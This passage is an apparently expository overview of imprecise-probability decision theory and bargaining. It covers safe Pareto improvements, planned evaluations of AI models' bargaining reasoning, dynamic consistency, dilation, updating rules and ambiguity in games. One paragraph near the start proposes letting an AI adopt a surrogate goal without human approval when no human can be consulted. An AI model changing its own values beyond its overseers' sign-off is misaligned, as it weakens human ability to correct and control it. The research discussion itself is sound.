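DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assumption. Their players are certain that a program which doesn't renegotiate with them will respond exactly as it would have to their default program. For the payoff floor, the players must also be certain that adding the floor outcomes to their sets will not lead the other side to withdraw outcomes they would have preferred. Under these assumptions, a player never expects to lose by renegotiating, whatever else it believes. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects to do equally well either way will renegotiate.

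This is less demanding than a full set of probabilities, but it is still a belief about a stranger. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends it on the grounds that an agent can withhold its fallback offer from anyone who bargains harder against agents that use SPIs. Those bargainers would then lose the fallback offer that made bargaining harder attractive. The defense is weaker if the counterpart relies on crude information, such as only checking whether an agent uses SPIs and treating all such agents as soft. That counterpart may not notice that this agent withholds its offer from aggressive bargainers.

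An agent with a credal set could apply the worst-case rule here too. In the example, it would offer to renegotiate only if every credible response left it at least as well off. If the set includes harsh enough punishment for the offer, the agent would decline a change that benefits everyone who adopts it.

### Open questions and tests of AI models

The Center's agenda describes several parts of the theory as unsettled, including the assumption in existing results that both sides commit at the same time. An agent that announces its commitment early could influence what the other side chooses, which changes the incentives. Unpublished work by the Center suggests that the main argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but the Center has not yet checked this precisely.

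The published method for reaching the payoff floor offers that floor to any program of the right type, however aggressively the program bargains, so a counterpart has little to lose by demanding more. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this problem, but the Center still wants to confirm that the proof holds with this change. The method also requires each agent to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Verifying only that an AI has a surrogate goal and makes its own bargaining decisions would be easier and may be enough, but this is also unconfirmed.

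Early decisions could make SPIs impossible later. If two AI systems each commit a successor to demanding 60 percent of a resource before learning of the other's commitment, they lock in a conflict. A promise to back down if the demands clash might not help, because each system may fear that the other would exploit it. Developers could also rule out SPIs by accident. A rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if no human were left to ask. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when checking with humans is impossible.

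The Center plans to test whether current models would make such mistakes. It will look for models that recommend an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, misjudge whether a proposal is an SPI, or reject one because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives. It will also look for overconfidence about questions on which experts disagree. The planned tests start with conversations and move on to negotiations between models that delegate to other agents.

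The agenda so far reports only anecdotal evidence that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though useful for some tasks. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is a follow-up guide to running the tests. It covers the initial workflow, the next steps and which failures should count as unambiguous. The Center considers it plausible that clear failures will turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

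## Whether plans survive new information

Most of the comparisons so far involve a single choice. In a longer negotiation, an agent makes a plan, learns something about its counterpart, and then chooses again. A Bayesian agent still wants to carry out its original plan, but an agent with a credal set may want to abandon it, even if the plan already accounted for what it learned.

### A plan the agent abandons

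Suppose an agent knows that a third of its possible counterparts are matchers and the rest are conceders or hardliners in unknown proportion. A conceder yields in the first round, and the agent wins 90 units. If the counterpart doesn't yield, the agent sends one of two replies. One works only on matchers and the other only on hardliners, and the right reply also wins 90 units.

| Counterpart | Share of counterparts | Plan: matcher reply | Plan: hardliner reply |
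|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | 1/3 | 90 | 0 |
| Hardliner | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 | 90 |
| Conceder | the remainder | 90 | 90 |

The agent compares the two plans before the first round. The matcher reply fails only against hardliners, who may make up between zero and two thirds of counterparts, so its expected utility is between 30 and 90. The hardliner reply fails only against matchers, and its expected utility is exactly 60. A maxmin agent, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the credal set, plans to send the hardliner reply.

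Now the first round ends without a concession, and the agent updates every distribution in its credal set by Bayes' rule. If *h* is the share of hardliners, the probability that this counterpart is a matcher becomes

(1/3) / (1/3 + *h*),

which is 1 if there are no hardliners and 1/3 if *h* = 2/3. The matcher reply is now worth between 30 and 90, and the hardliner reply between 0 and 60. The agent drops its plan and sends the matcher reply.

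Beforehand, the conceders offset the risk of the hardliner reply, because fewer hardliners meant more conceders and the agent won against both. Once the agent knows it isn't facing a conceder, the hardliner reply looks risky, so the agent switches. But it knew from the start that it would need a reply only if the counterpart didn't concede. By switching, it gives up a plan that guaranteed an average of 60 for one that guarantees 30.

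Randomizing reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. After the first round, choosing between the replies by coin toss wins 45 on average whatever *h* is, so a maxmin agent that can randomize prefers the toss to either reply. At the start, though, a plan to toss the coin guarantees an average of only 45.

### Two properties that conflict

The agent violated dynamic consistency, which requires that after learning something, an agent still wants to carry out the plan it judged best beforehand. But it respected consequentialism, which here, unlike in ethics, means that choice depends only on what can still happen. Its second choice ignored what it would have won from a conceder, since that possibility had been ruled out.

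A different updating rule can't reconcile the two properties. Consider a second version of the game in which a conceder walks away and the agent gets nothing. The matcher reply then guarantees 30 and the hardliner reply guarantees 0, so the agent plans to send the matcher reply. Once the first round has passed without a concession, the agent has the same information and the same two replies, with the same payoffs, in both versions. A consequentialist agent must therefore choose the same reply in both, but it had planned different ones, so it breaks one of its plans.

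The two versions reproduce Ellsberg's bets on the three-color urn, with matchers as the red balls, hardliners as the black ones and conceders as the yellow ones. The usual choices in those bets violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the principle is equivalent to having both properties, so an agent that makes Ellsberg's choices has to give up at least part of one.

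Rules that leave options unranked face a milder difficulty. Both before and after the first round, the hardliner reply is better when *h* is above 1/3 and the matcher reply is better when it is below. E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one distribution, so it permits both replies at both points. The agent may keep its plan, but the rule doesn't require it to.

### Paying to avoid free information

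In the example, the probability of facing a matcher starts at exactly 1/3 and then widens to a range from 1/3 to 1. Philosophers and statisticians call this widening dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a starker case, due to the philosopher Roger White, in which the range widens whatever the agent learns:

1. White has a statement about which you know nothing. On the heads side of a fair coin he writes either the statement or its denial, whichever is true, and he writes the other one on the tails side.
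2. He paints over the coin's markings, so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it.
3. The coin lands with the statement facing up. It has therefore landed heads if and only if the statement is true.

Before the toss, the probability of heads was one half. Now it equals the probability of the statement, which for you could be anything from 0 to 1. If the denial had landed face up, the range would have been just as wide.

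White considers this a defect. If you know that your range for heads will soon be 0 to 1 regardless of what you see, it seems you should adopt that range now. One reply is that the two sets of beliefs you might end up with differ, even though they give heads the same range, because a distribution that makes heads likely after one result makes it unlikely after the other. One can also imagine people who hold different precise opinions about the statement. They all start at one half for heads and then disagree, though none has reasoned badly.

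These replies defend the beliefs, but dilation can still harm the agent when it has to choose. Suppose someone offers a bet that wins 60 on heads and loses 40 on tails. Before the toss, the bet is worth 10. After seeing the coin, a maxmin agent values it at −40 and refuses. An agent that has to look at the coin before deciding would therefore pay up to 10 not to look.

The negotiating agent expects free information to hurt it. If it can reply before it hears whether the counterpart has conceded, it sends the hardliner reply and guarantees itself 60. If it hears first, it will send the matcher reply, which guarantees 30. An agent that foresees this would give up as much as 30 to stay uninformed for a round. A Bayesian, by contrast, expects free information to help or at worst make no difference, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967.

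### Elga's two bets

Another argument, from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), uses a sequence of choices to conclude that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities. It applies to all imprecise probabilities, including those of agents that follow E-admissibility. In the argument, an agent will be offered two bets on the same event, one after the other.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
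|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |

If the probability of the event is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet alone has an expected value between −$5 and $10, and refusing it is worth $0. An agent that compares each bet only with refusing it could reasonably turn down both and miss the sure $5 from taking both. Elga holds that a rational agent told about both bets in advance would never turn down both, and that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities forbids doing so.

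Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that maxmin does forbid it. The proof assumes that the agent knows both bets are coming, expects its opinion about the event not to change, will remember its first choice, and expects to follow the same rule the second time. If *a* is the lowest credible probability of the event, there are two cases:

- If *a* is above 0.4, bet B has a worst-case value of 25*a* − 10, which is more than zero. An agent that refused A would therefore accept B.
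- If *a* is 0.4 or less, refusing A guarantees nothing, because B might be a bad bet too. Accepting A guarantees at least $5, because the agent can then accept B. It therefore accepts A.

This also answers part of Soares's case against maxmin. "Sir Percy" refused two bets that together paid 10 cents for certain, but he judged each one as if the other didn't exist. If he had known the second bet was coming, maxmin would have led him to accept the first.

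Chandler also shows that, under the same assumptions, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can permit an agent to refuse both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since acknowledged in an erratum that some rules forbid refusing both.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. They think a rule may permit refusing both bets, as long as it doesn't require this. They add that the kind of rule Chandler discusses has odd consequences in other problems, and that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable.

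Elga admits he has no further argument for the principle and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. For someone designing an agent that handles money, giving up a sure $5 is a defect whether or not philosophers count it as irrational. A fairly simple remedy is to have the agent evaluate the two bets as a package. Accepting both beats refusing both under every distribution, so an agent that plans to accept both and sticks to the plan gets the $5 even though its probabilities are imprecise.

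### The 2009 exchange

Economists had known about these conflicts for years when Al-Najjar and Weinstein brought them together in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) to argue against treating ambiguity aversion as rational. The final version, *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), appeared in *Economics and Philosophy* with several replies. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person who made it wouldn't regret it after hearing an analysis of the decision. They argue that Ellsberg's choices fail this test once time passes between choices, however the person handles the conflict.

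An agent that doesn't foresee its change of plan can end up with a dominated result. Suppose the negotiating agent can lock in the matcher reply for free or give up 1 unit to keep both replies open. It gives up the unit because it intends to send the hardliner reply, but then it sends the matcher reply. It ends up 1 unit worse off against every kind of counterpart than if it had locked that reply in.

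Someone who does foresee the change may refuse free information, as in the last two examples. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange because the usual reason for ambiguity aversion is a lack of reliable information.

An agent that sticks to its plan seems to care about sunk costs. Suppose it normally gets nothing from a counterpart that concedes, but can pay 27 units beforehand to raise that to 90. The agent pays, because paying guarantees 60 − 27 = 33 with the hardliner reply, while not paying guarantees only 30 with the matcher reply. If the counterpart then doesn't concede, the 27 units are gone and the improvement they bought no longer matters. Yet the agent sends the hardliner reply if it paid and the matcher reply if it didn't.

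Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to calling a credal set "beliefs". To an economist, beliefs are the part of a person's preferences that changes only in response to facts, and they lead to the same choice whether the person plans ahead or waits for the news. Credal sets can't always meet both conditions.

Siniscalchi accepts nearly all of the examples but disputes what they prove. A theorist can have any two of three things: full freedom in representing attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. Someone who rejects ambiguity aversion because it requires giving up one of these is expressing a preference about theories. Siniscalchi would also test for regret earlier, by giving people all the time they want to reconsider their preferences. If their preferences at different times still conflict, pointing out the conflict again is not a criticism of how they handle it.

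The reply is most persuasive about information. Waiting for the counterpart's answer gives the negotiating agent new information, but it also leaves the choice to a later self with different priorities. An agent that gives something up to stay uninformed does so to keep that later self from choosing. If the agent could commit to a complete plan in advance, information would never hurt it, because it could always commit to ignoring what it learned.

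Siniscalchi uses a modified example to separate the value of information from the effect of being unable to commit. In the negotiation, the example would correspond to a conceder that also needs the matcher reply. Without news, the agent does best by always sending the matcher reply, which guarantees 30. With news and the ability to commit to a plan, it could send the matcher reply to conceders and the hardliner reply to everyone else, which guarantees 60. With news but without that ability, it will send the matcher reply to everyone, which guarantees only 30. The news could therefore add 30 units to the guarantee, but the agent loses that entire gain if it cannot commit.

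Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the reply that people can commit to a plan in advance. They think it makes sense for a smoker to throw away cigarettes, because the craving has a physical cause that reasoning can't remove. But they argue that people choose how to handle ambiguity and can revise that choice. Siniscalchi answers that people who disliked the consequences of their approach would already have revised it, and sees no objective way to separate legitimate urges from illegitimate ones.

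Other contributors questioned how widely the criticism applies. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, argues that many of its key arguments don't apply to newer models of ambiguity, and that Ellsberg's urns are a poor guide to why a reasonable person might care about ambiguity. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that theorists had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but proposes that people facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices, which can legitimately depend on context. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) open their *Rejoinder* by crediting Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing real weaknesses in the Bayesian approach, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

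Siniscalchi seems right that ambiguity-averse people don't have to change their preferences to avoid contradiction. But this defense fits people better than software. A theorist may have to accept a person's considered preferences, while a designer chooses how an agent will update and can compare the results before deploying it.

### Foreseeing the change or binding the agent

The main ways to resolve the conflict lead to different replies in the original negotiation, where a concession is worth 90. The table lists what a maxmin agent does under each one when the counterpart hasn't conceded.

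| Approach | Reply sent | Worst-case average, judged at the start | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee the change | Matcher | 30 | dynamic consistency |
| Commit to the plan | Hardliner | 60 | consequentialism |
| Restrict the credal set | Matcher | 30 | free choice of credal set |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's updating | Hardliner | 60 | consequentialism |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Hardliner | 60 | consequentialism |

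Siniscalchi favors the first approach, which economists call sophisticated choice. The agent works backward from the end, predicts what it will want at each later point, and then chooses the best plan among those it will follow. In the negotiation, it knows that it will send the matcher reply, so it values the game at 30. It would therefore accept 40 units not to play, although it would play if it could rely on itself to send the hardliner reply.

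An agent that commits to its plan, which philosophers call a resolute agent, keeps the guarantee of 60. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) compares such an agent with two others on a small decision tree. The example uses known odds and a rule that distorts probabilities, but it produces the same kind of reversal. As valued at the start, the resolute agent's plan is worth 1,125, the sophisticated agent's safe option is worth 1,000, and the plan followed by an agent that doesn't look ahead is worth 924.

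Kikuti and colleagues nevertheless prefer consequentialism. A resolute agent has to compare every complete plan at the start, which soon becomes impractical as the number of rounds grows, whereas a consequentialist can deal with each situation separately. An observer also can't infer a resolute agent's current preferences from its choices. Commitment should be easier for software than for people, because a designer can fix the policy before the negotiation begins, but that policy then has to cover whatever the counterpart might do, including moves nobody expected.

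### Changing the credal set

Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both properties by limiting which credal sets an agent may have. They prove that an agent that follows maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its credal set is "rectangular" and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

To check whether a set is rectangular, take any two distributions from it. Combine the first one's probabilities for what the agent will learn with the second one's probabilities for everything else, given what it learns. The result must also be in the set. The negotiating agent's credal set fails this test:

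1. In the first distribution, there are no hardliners. A third of counterparts are matchers, so the probability of no concession is 1/3.
2. In the second, there are no conceders. Among counterparts that don't concede, 1/3 are matchers and 2/3 are hardliners.
3. The combination makes 1/9 of all counterparts matchers, 2/9 hardliners and 2/3 conceders. The agent knows that 1/3 are matchers, so this distribution isn't in its set.

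If the designer adds every such combination, the share of matchers can be anything from 1/9 to 1. The hardliner reply then guarantees nothing even at the start, while the matcher reply still guarantees 30. The agent plans the matcher reply and never changes its mind, but it has had to disregard the only thing it knew for certain, that the share of matchers is 1/3. If the designer instead keeps that share fixed and removes distributions, only a set with a single distribution passes the test, and the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian.

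The restriction is harmless for some kinds of news. For example, if the first round revealed only whether the counterpart was a matcher, the original set would already be rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't apply only to convenient kinds of news. Their objection matters more in bargaining than in many other settings, because a counterpart can influence what the agent learns and when. The smooth model, which weights the distributions in the credal set instead of using only the worst one, has a similar restriction. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) identifies the condition under which that model can satisfy both properties.

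Hanany and Klibanoff let the agent start with any credal set but change its updating rule. After the news, the agent keeps only distributions under which it still wants to follow its plan. In the negotiation, it can discard those in which hardliners make up less than 1/6 of all counterparts. Each reply then guarantees 30, so the agent has no reason to abandon the hardliner reply. If it can toss a coin between the replies, it must discard every distribution with a hardliner share below 1/3.

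For the smooth model, Hanany and Klibanoff adjust the weights on the possibilities without discarding any. Suppose the agent considers two shares of hardliners equally likely, 2/9 and 4/9. The lack of a concession is evidence for the larger share, so Bayes' rule lowers the weight on 2/9 from 0.5 to 0.417. With winning worth 1 and ambiguity aversion of strength 1, their rule lowers it to 0.376 if the agent planned the hardliner reply. In the version where conceders pay nothing and the agent planned the matcher reply, their rule gives a weight of 0.459. Each adjustment is enough for the agent to keep its plan.

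These agents draw different conclusions from the same news, depending on what they would have won if the opponent had conceded. Siniscalchi is otherwise relaxed about the conflict, but he finds this troubling. In one of his examples, two agents learn the same thing about the same urn. One then treats the odds as known and the other treats them as ambiguous, only because their payoffs differed in an outcome that has since been ruled out. Ellsberg described ambiguity as depending on the information someone has, and these two agents have the same information.

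Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that the rule is circular, because the agent has to know what it will do before it can update its beliefs, whereas agents normally update to find out what to do. Hanany and Klibanoff defend the rule on the grounds that no other way of updating serves the agent better as judged from the start, so an agent choosing a rule in advance would pick this one. A designer is in a similar position, since designers do choose in advance. The updated credal set is then best understood as a device for carrying out the plan, and it would be a mistake to report it as the agent's estimate of how common hardliners are.

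### Carrying forward the value of lost branches

Infra-Bayesianism, the learning theory built on sets of distributions, keeps the plan without discarding any distributions. Aryal and colleagues store each distribution with an added number, the offset, which starts at zero. When the agent learns something, it does the following for each distribution:

1. It keeps the original probabilities of the possibilities that remain, without scaling them up to add to one.
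2. It works out what it would have earned on average from the possibilities now ruled out, and adds that to the offset.
3. It values each option by the payoffs that remain, weighted by the probabilities from step 1, plus the offset.

The agent then compares the options by their worst cases, as before. Rescaling the whole set at the end doesn't affect the ranking. After a first round without a concession, the offset is 90 times the share of conceders.

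| Share of hardliners | Offset | Value of matcher reply | Value of hardliner reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 + 60 = 90 | 0 + 60 = 60 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 60 + 0 = 60 |

The agent keeps its plan because the hardliner reply is still worth 60 in every row, while the matcher reply can be worth as little as 30. The distribution in which the hardliner reply never works is also the one in which the agent would have won most from conceders. The offset keeps that hedge in the calculation even after the agent has ruled out conceders.

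Earlier rules filled in the lost branch with an assumed payoff. Wang (2003) describes a result of Gilboa and Schmeidler's for a related model, in which such rules must assume either the highest or the lowest possible payoff if the updated preferences are to have the same form as the original ones. In the negotiation, assuming the highest leads to the hardliner reply and assuming the lowest leads to the matcher reply, so each assumption preserves the plan in only one version of the game. The infra-Bayesian agent preserves the plan in both versions because it uses the payoff the branch actually offered, which is 90 in one and 0 in the other.

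It can do this only because its updated beliefs are no longer just a set of probabilities. Mark Machina and David Schmeidler developed a similar rule for other preferences, but Hanany and Klibanoff reject it because it can turn an agent that fits a familiar model into one that doesn't. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this problem because its definition of beliefs includes offsets from the beginning.

Like the other two approaches that preserve the plan, the infra-Bayesian update explicitly abandons consequentialism, so the sunk-cost objection applies to it too. It also requires calculating what the agent would have earned on branches that didn't happen. That is easy here because a concession ends the game. If the agent would have had further choices after a concession, the offset would depend on how it planned to make them, and the agent would again have to work out much of its plan in advance.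 The experiments by Aryal and colleagues don't test such cases.

### How a counterpart can exploit changing plans

An agent that adopts none of these approaches updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, follows maxmin at each step, and doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. Suppose its counterpart runs the negotiation on a platform that lists the matcher reply as the agent's default and charges 25 units for each change. Before the first round, switching to the hardliner reply raises the agent's guarantee from 30 to 60 − 25 = 35, so the agent switches. If the counterpart doesn't concede, switching back raises the guarantee from 0 to 30 − 25 = 5, so the agent switches back. It has then spent 50 units to return to its original reply. If the counterpart does concede, the agent has still spent 25 units on a reply it didn't need.

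A hardliner may not need to charge anything. If it prefers to receive the wrong reply, it only has to let the agent reconsider after the first round, and the agent will abandon its original plan, which would have beaten the hardliner.

An agent that foresees how its plan will change avoids paying the fee twice, because it can see that it would reverse the first switch. But it would still pay the counterpart up to 5 units to withhold the first-round result until the agent had replied, or to make the first switch irreversible, because the hardliner reply would then guarantee 35 after the switching fee instead of 30. If switching were free, it would pay up to 30. An agent that keeps its plan pays for at most the first switch and gets the guarantee it paid for. The counterpart can't profit by charging it to switch back or to withhold the result.

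## What happens when both sides are cautious

The counterpart may know equally little about the agent and be just as cautious. If two maxmin agents that know nothing about each other play the claim game, each claims 30. They avoid a clash but leave 40 of the 100 units unclaimed. Two agents that minimize their largest regret would each claim 50 and leave nothing unclaimed. If only one side is a maxmin agent and the other predicts this, the maxmin agent still gets its 30, but the other takes 70.

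The outcome depends on what the agents believe about each other. Game theorists usually model these beliefs using equilibrium, which they had to redefine for players who cannot assign probabilities to their opponents' behavior.

### Equilibrium with ambiguous beliefs

Because a Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs, it leaves no room for strategic ambiguity: each player knows the other's strategy, even if that strategy is a coin toss. Bade compares several definitions that relax this requirement. In each one, a player maximizes its lowest expected utility over a credal set, and the set only has to be close enough to what the other player really does. The definitions differ in what counts as close enough:

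- Peter Klibanoff requires only that the set contain the other player's actual strategy.
- James Dow and Sérgio Werlang also exclude any set with a distribution that leaves out some of the other player's actual moves and adds no new ones.
- Massimo Marinacci requires every distribution in the set to give some probability to each move the other player actually makes.
- Kin Chung Lo requires every move that any distribution allows to be a best reply for the player who would make it.

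Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey developed Dow and Werlang's approach further, and Hartmann and Kelsey give a recent version. In their equilibrium, at least one of a player's moves must have positive probability under every distribution in the other's credal set, and all such moves must be best replies. They fix the size and shape of each credal set and shift it until beliefs and best replies are consistent. They prove that this is always possible, for optimists as well as pessimists, provided the set isn't so large that no move has positive probability under every distribution in it. De Marco's *Ambiguous Games without a State Space and Full Rationality* (2016) guarantees an equilibrium under strategic ambiguity only for pessimists. Hartmann and Kelsey's result is broader because their equilibrium consists of beliefs about pure strategies, not randomized strategies.

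To apply their definition to the claim game, suppose each player puts weight 1 − δ on its best guess about the other's claim and weight δ, its distrust of that guess, on the worst outcome (neo-additive beliefs with α = 1). If a player expects a claim of 50, claiming 50 is worth 50 × (1 − δ), which is at least 30 when δ is 0.4 or less. If it expects a claim of 30, claiming 70 is worth 70 × (1 − δ), which is at least 30 when δ is 4/7 or less. The table lists the equilibria in which each player's best guess is a single claim.

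| Distrust on both sides | Equilibrium claims |
|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 50 and 50, or 70 and 30 |
| between 0.4 and 0.57 | 70 and 30 |
| above 0.57 | 30 and 30 |

Moderate distrust rules out the equal split but not the unequal one, because it takes more distrust for a player to abandon a claim of 70 for 30 than to abandon a claim of 50. The unequal split requires both players to guess the same answer about which of them will claim 30, and strangers have no obvious way to coordinate those guesses. If both players' distrust is above 4/7, both claim 30. If only one player's is, that player claims 30 whatever it expects the other to do, and the other claims 70.

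### Whether ambiguity is really the cause

Bade doubts that results like these come from ambiguity aversion. One of the examples is a game of Klibanoff's, with Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays T | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Ann plays D | 0, 4 | 0, −100 |

Ann always does better with T. If Bob is sure she will play it, he plays R and gets 2. Suppose instead that he is a maxmin player who thinks the probability of D could be anything from 0 to 0.9. He then plays L to avoid losing 100, so he gets nothing and Ann gets 3 instead of 1. (If he can randomize, he still plays L about 96 percent of the time.)

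But a Bayesian Bob who gave D a probability of just 2 percent would also play L. The outcome changes because Bob considers a move possible that Ann knows she will never make. Bade therefore studies players who agree about which events are possible and who may base their moves on ambiguous events. For example, a professor might choose an exam topic by whether her basil plant has grown more than 300 leaves. In two-player games, such players who are ambiguity-averse can reach exactly the same combinations of moves as in Nash equilibrium. The only exceptions are equilibria in which someone uses a move that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

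The theorem applies to players who understand each other fairly well. An agent facing a stranger usually can't rule out everything the stranger has ruled out, so they disagree about what is possible. Caution can then change the outcome, as it does for Bob. However, a Bayesian with the same doubts might be cautious too.

### Creating ambiguity on purpose

The situation changes with three players, because one can use ambiguity to influence the other two. *Ellsberg games* (Riedel and Sass, 2014) lets players choose their moves by drawing from an Ellsberg urn as well as by tossing coins or rolling dice. An urn might hold 100 balls, 30 to 50 of them red. A player who attacks on drawing a red ball then attacks with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and nobody, including the player, knows the exact probability.

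Sass (2013), in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, proves that every Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium when such urns are available. Sass also shows that a player benefits from using its own urn only if this changes what the others do. If their strategies stay the same, some ordinary randomization does at least as well.

Sass's main example is a peace negotiation devised by Joseph Greenberg. Two small countries, A and B, each choose war or peace. If war breaks out, a superpower punishes one of them, but it can't tell which one started the war. The payoffs are listed in the order A, B, superpower.

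| Countries' choices | Superpower punishes A | Superpower punishes B |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses war | 0, 9, 1 | 9, 0, 0 |
| A chooses peace, B chooses war | 3, 9, 0 | 6, 0, 1 |
| Both choose peace | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

Suppose the superpower would punish A with a known probability *P*. If B is peaceful, A gets 9 × (1 − *P*) on average from starting a war, so A keeps the peace only if *P* is at least 5/9. B gets 9 × *P* on average from starting one, so B keeps the peace only if *P* is at most 4/9. No value of *P* deters both countries. In the only Nash equilibrium, B chooses war, A and the superpower each toss a fair coin, and war is certain. The average payoffs are 4.5 for A, 4.5 for B and 0.5 for the superpower.

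Now suppose the superpower uses an urn that makes *P* anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and both countries follow the maxmin rule. A's worst case is *P* = 0.6, so it values war at 9 × 0.4 = 3.6. B's worst case is *P* = 0.4, so it also values war at 3.6. Peace is worth 4, so both choose it. They do so even though the two worst cases can't both be true, because each country considers only its own.

Peace raises the total payoff from 9.5 to 12, but all the gain goes to the superpower. The two countries get 4 each instead of an average of 4.5, so their caution prevents the war but leaves them slightly worse off. The scheme also depends on that caution, because a country that took the midpoint of the range as the odds would expect 4.5 from war and start one.

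Bade gives a similar example, based on one of Robert Aumann's games. Two players cooperate because a third player's choice is ambiguous, and all three get a payoff of 3. No Nash equilibrium of the game produces this outcome.

In a two-player game, the player facing ambiguity can often neutralize it. In Sass's example, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 gets 3 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and −1 if they differ. If player 2 shows heads with an unknown probability between 1/4 and 1/2, a maxmin player 1 shows heads with probability 1/3 and averages 1/3 whatever player 2 does. Sass calls this choice an immunization strategy.

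### Ambiguous threats have to be credible

In Greenberg's game, the superpower has to punish someone if war breaks out. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, let it stay neutral instead. In their version, peace gives 5 to whichever small country the large one favors and 4 to everyone else. If the talks fail, the large country has two options:

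- It can punish one country, which then gets 0 while the other gets 10. The large country gets 1 if it punishes the one that broke off the talks and 0 if it punishes the other.
- It can stay neutral, which gives the small countries 6 each and the large country *x*.

The large country privately observes a signal, I or II, which has no effect on anyone's payoffs. It plans to punish country 1 after signal I and country 2 after signal II, and to favor the other country if there is peace. The small countries don't know how likely each signal is. They give equal weight to two hypotheses, that the signal is certain to be I and that it is certain to be II.

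For country 1, keeping the peace is worth 4 or 5, and breaking off the talks is worth 0 or 10. If it is neutral toward ambiguity, it compares averages of 4.5 and 5 and breaks off the talks. If it follows the smooth model, which penalizes options whose expected utility varies between distributions, it may prefer peace. With the exponential form of that model, ambiguity aversion of about 0.22 or more in both countries makes peace an equilibrium. If neither country is ambiguity averse, peace has zero probability in every equilibrium.

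In this equilibrium, each plan has to be optimal only from the start of the game, so the large country can make threats that it would never carry out. Hanany and colleagues therefore introduce a stricter condition, sequential optimality. Each player's strategy must be the best reply to the others' strategies at the start and at every later point where the player may have to act, including points that the players never expect to reach. At each of those points, the player must have some belief about what has happened that makes its planned move the best one. The condition doesn't specify how players update their beliefs, but Hanany and colleagues prove that it permits exactly the same strategies as it would if everyone used the plan-preserving rule that Hanany and Klibanoff had proposed for the smooth model.

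Under this condition, the outcome depends on *x*, the large country's payoff from staying neutral. If *x* is greater than 1, the large country won't punish anyone if the talks fail. The small countries foresee this and break off the talks, because neutrality gives them 6 each. Ambiguity about whom the large country would punish can't prevent this, since it has no motive to punish anyone. If *x* is 1 or less, punishment is credible, and enough ambiguity aversion can bring peace.

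The same theory explains why ambiguity aversion can look like disagreement. Each small country gives extra weight to the signal that is worse for it, so the two act as if they believed different odds, although their beliefs are identical. Hanany and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion makes more equilibria possible when players must share the same beliefs, but not when each player may hold any beliefs. This supports part of Bade's argument, since an observer who doesn't know the players' beliefs can't tell aversion from disagreement.

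### Trading and meeting with unknown preferences

*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) considers players who know which preferences the others might have but not how likely each one is. A plain worst-case rule often gives such players no guidance. Suppose two people each choose one of four places along a street. They want above all to meet, and each would rather meet close to their own starting point, but neither knows where the other starts.

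Suppose the first person will go to one end of the street or the other, depending on the starting point. The second person could then miss them at any of the four places, so all four have the same worst case, even the two in the middle, where a meeting is impossible. Under the plain rule, more than 96 percent of all combinations of plans in this game are equilibria.

The MINthenMAX rule picks the option with the best worst outcome and breaks ties by the best outcome. Under this rule, the second person goes to whichever end of the street is closer. This is more sensible, but the two will miss each other whenever they start near opposite ends. They would be certain to meet if both planned to go to the same place, which is also an equilibrium, but the rule doesn't select that equilibrium or determine which place to use.

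Nehama's other application is the sale of an item worth between 10 and 30 to the seller and between 20 and 40 to the buyer. Each names a price, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one kind of equilibrium, everyone who takes part names the same price. If that price is 25, sellers who value the item at more than 25 stay out, as do buyers who value it at less.

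Ambiguity makes another equilibrium possible, with prices of 15 and 35. A buyer bids 35 if they value the item above 35, and 15 otherwise. A seller asks 15 if they value the item below 15, and 35 otherwise. A buyer who values the item at 30 can't guarantee a profitable purchase, so every sensible bid has the same worst case, which is no trade. This buyer bids 15, hoping to meet a seller who asks 15.

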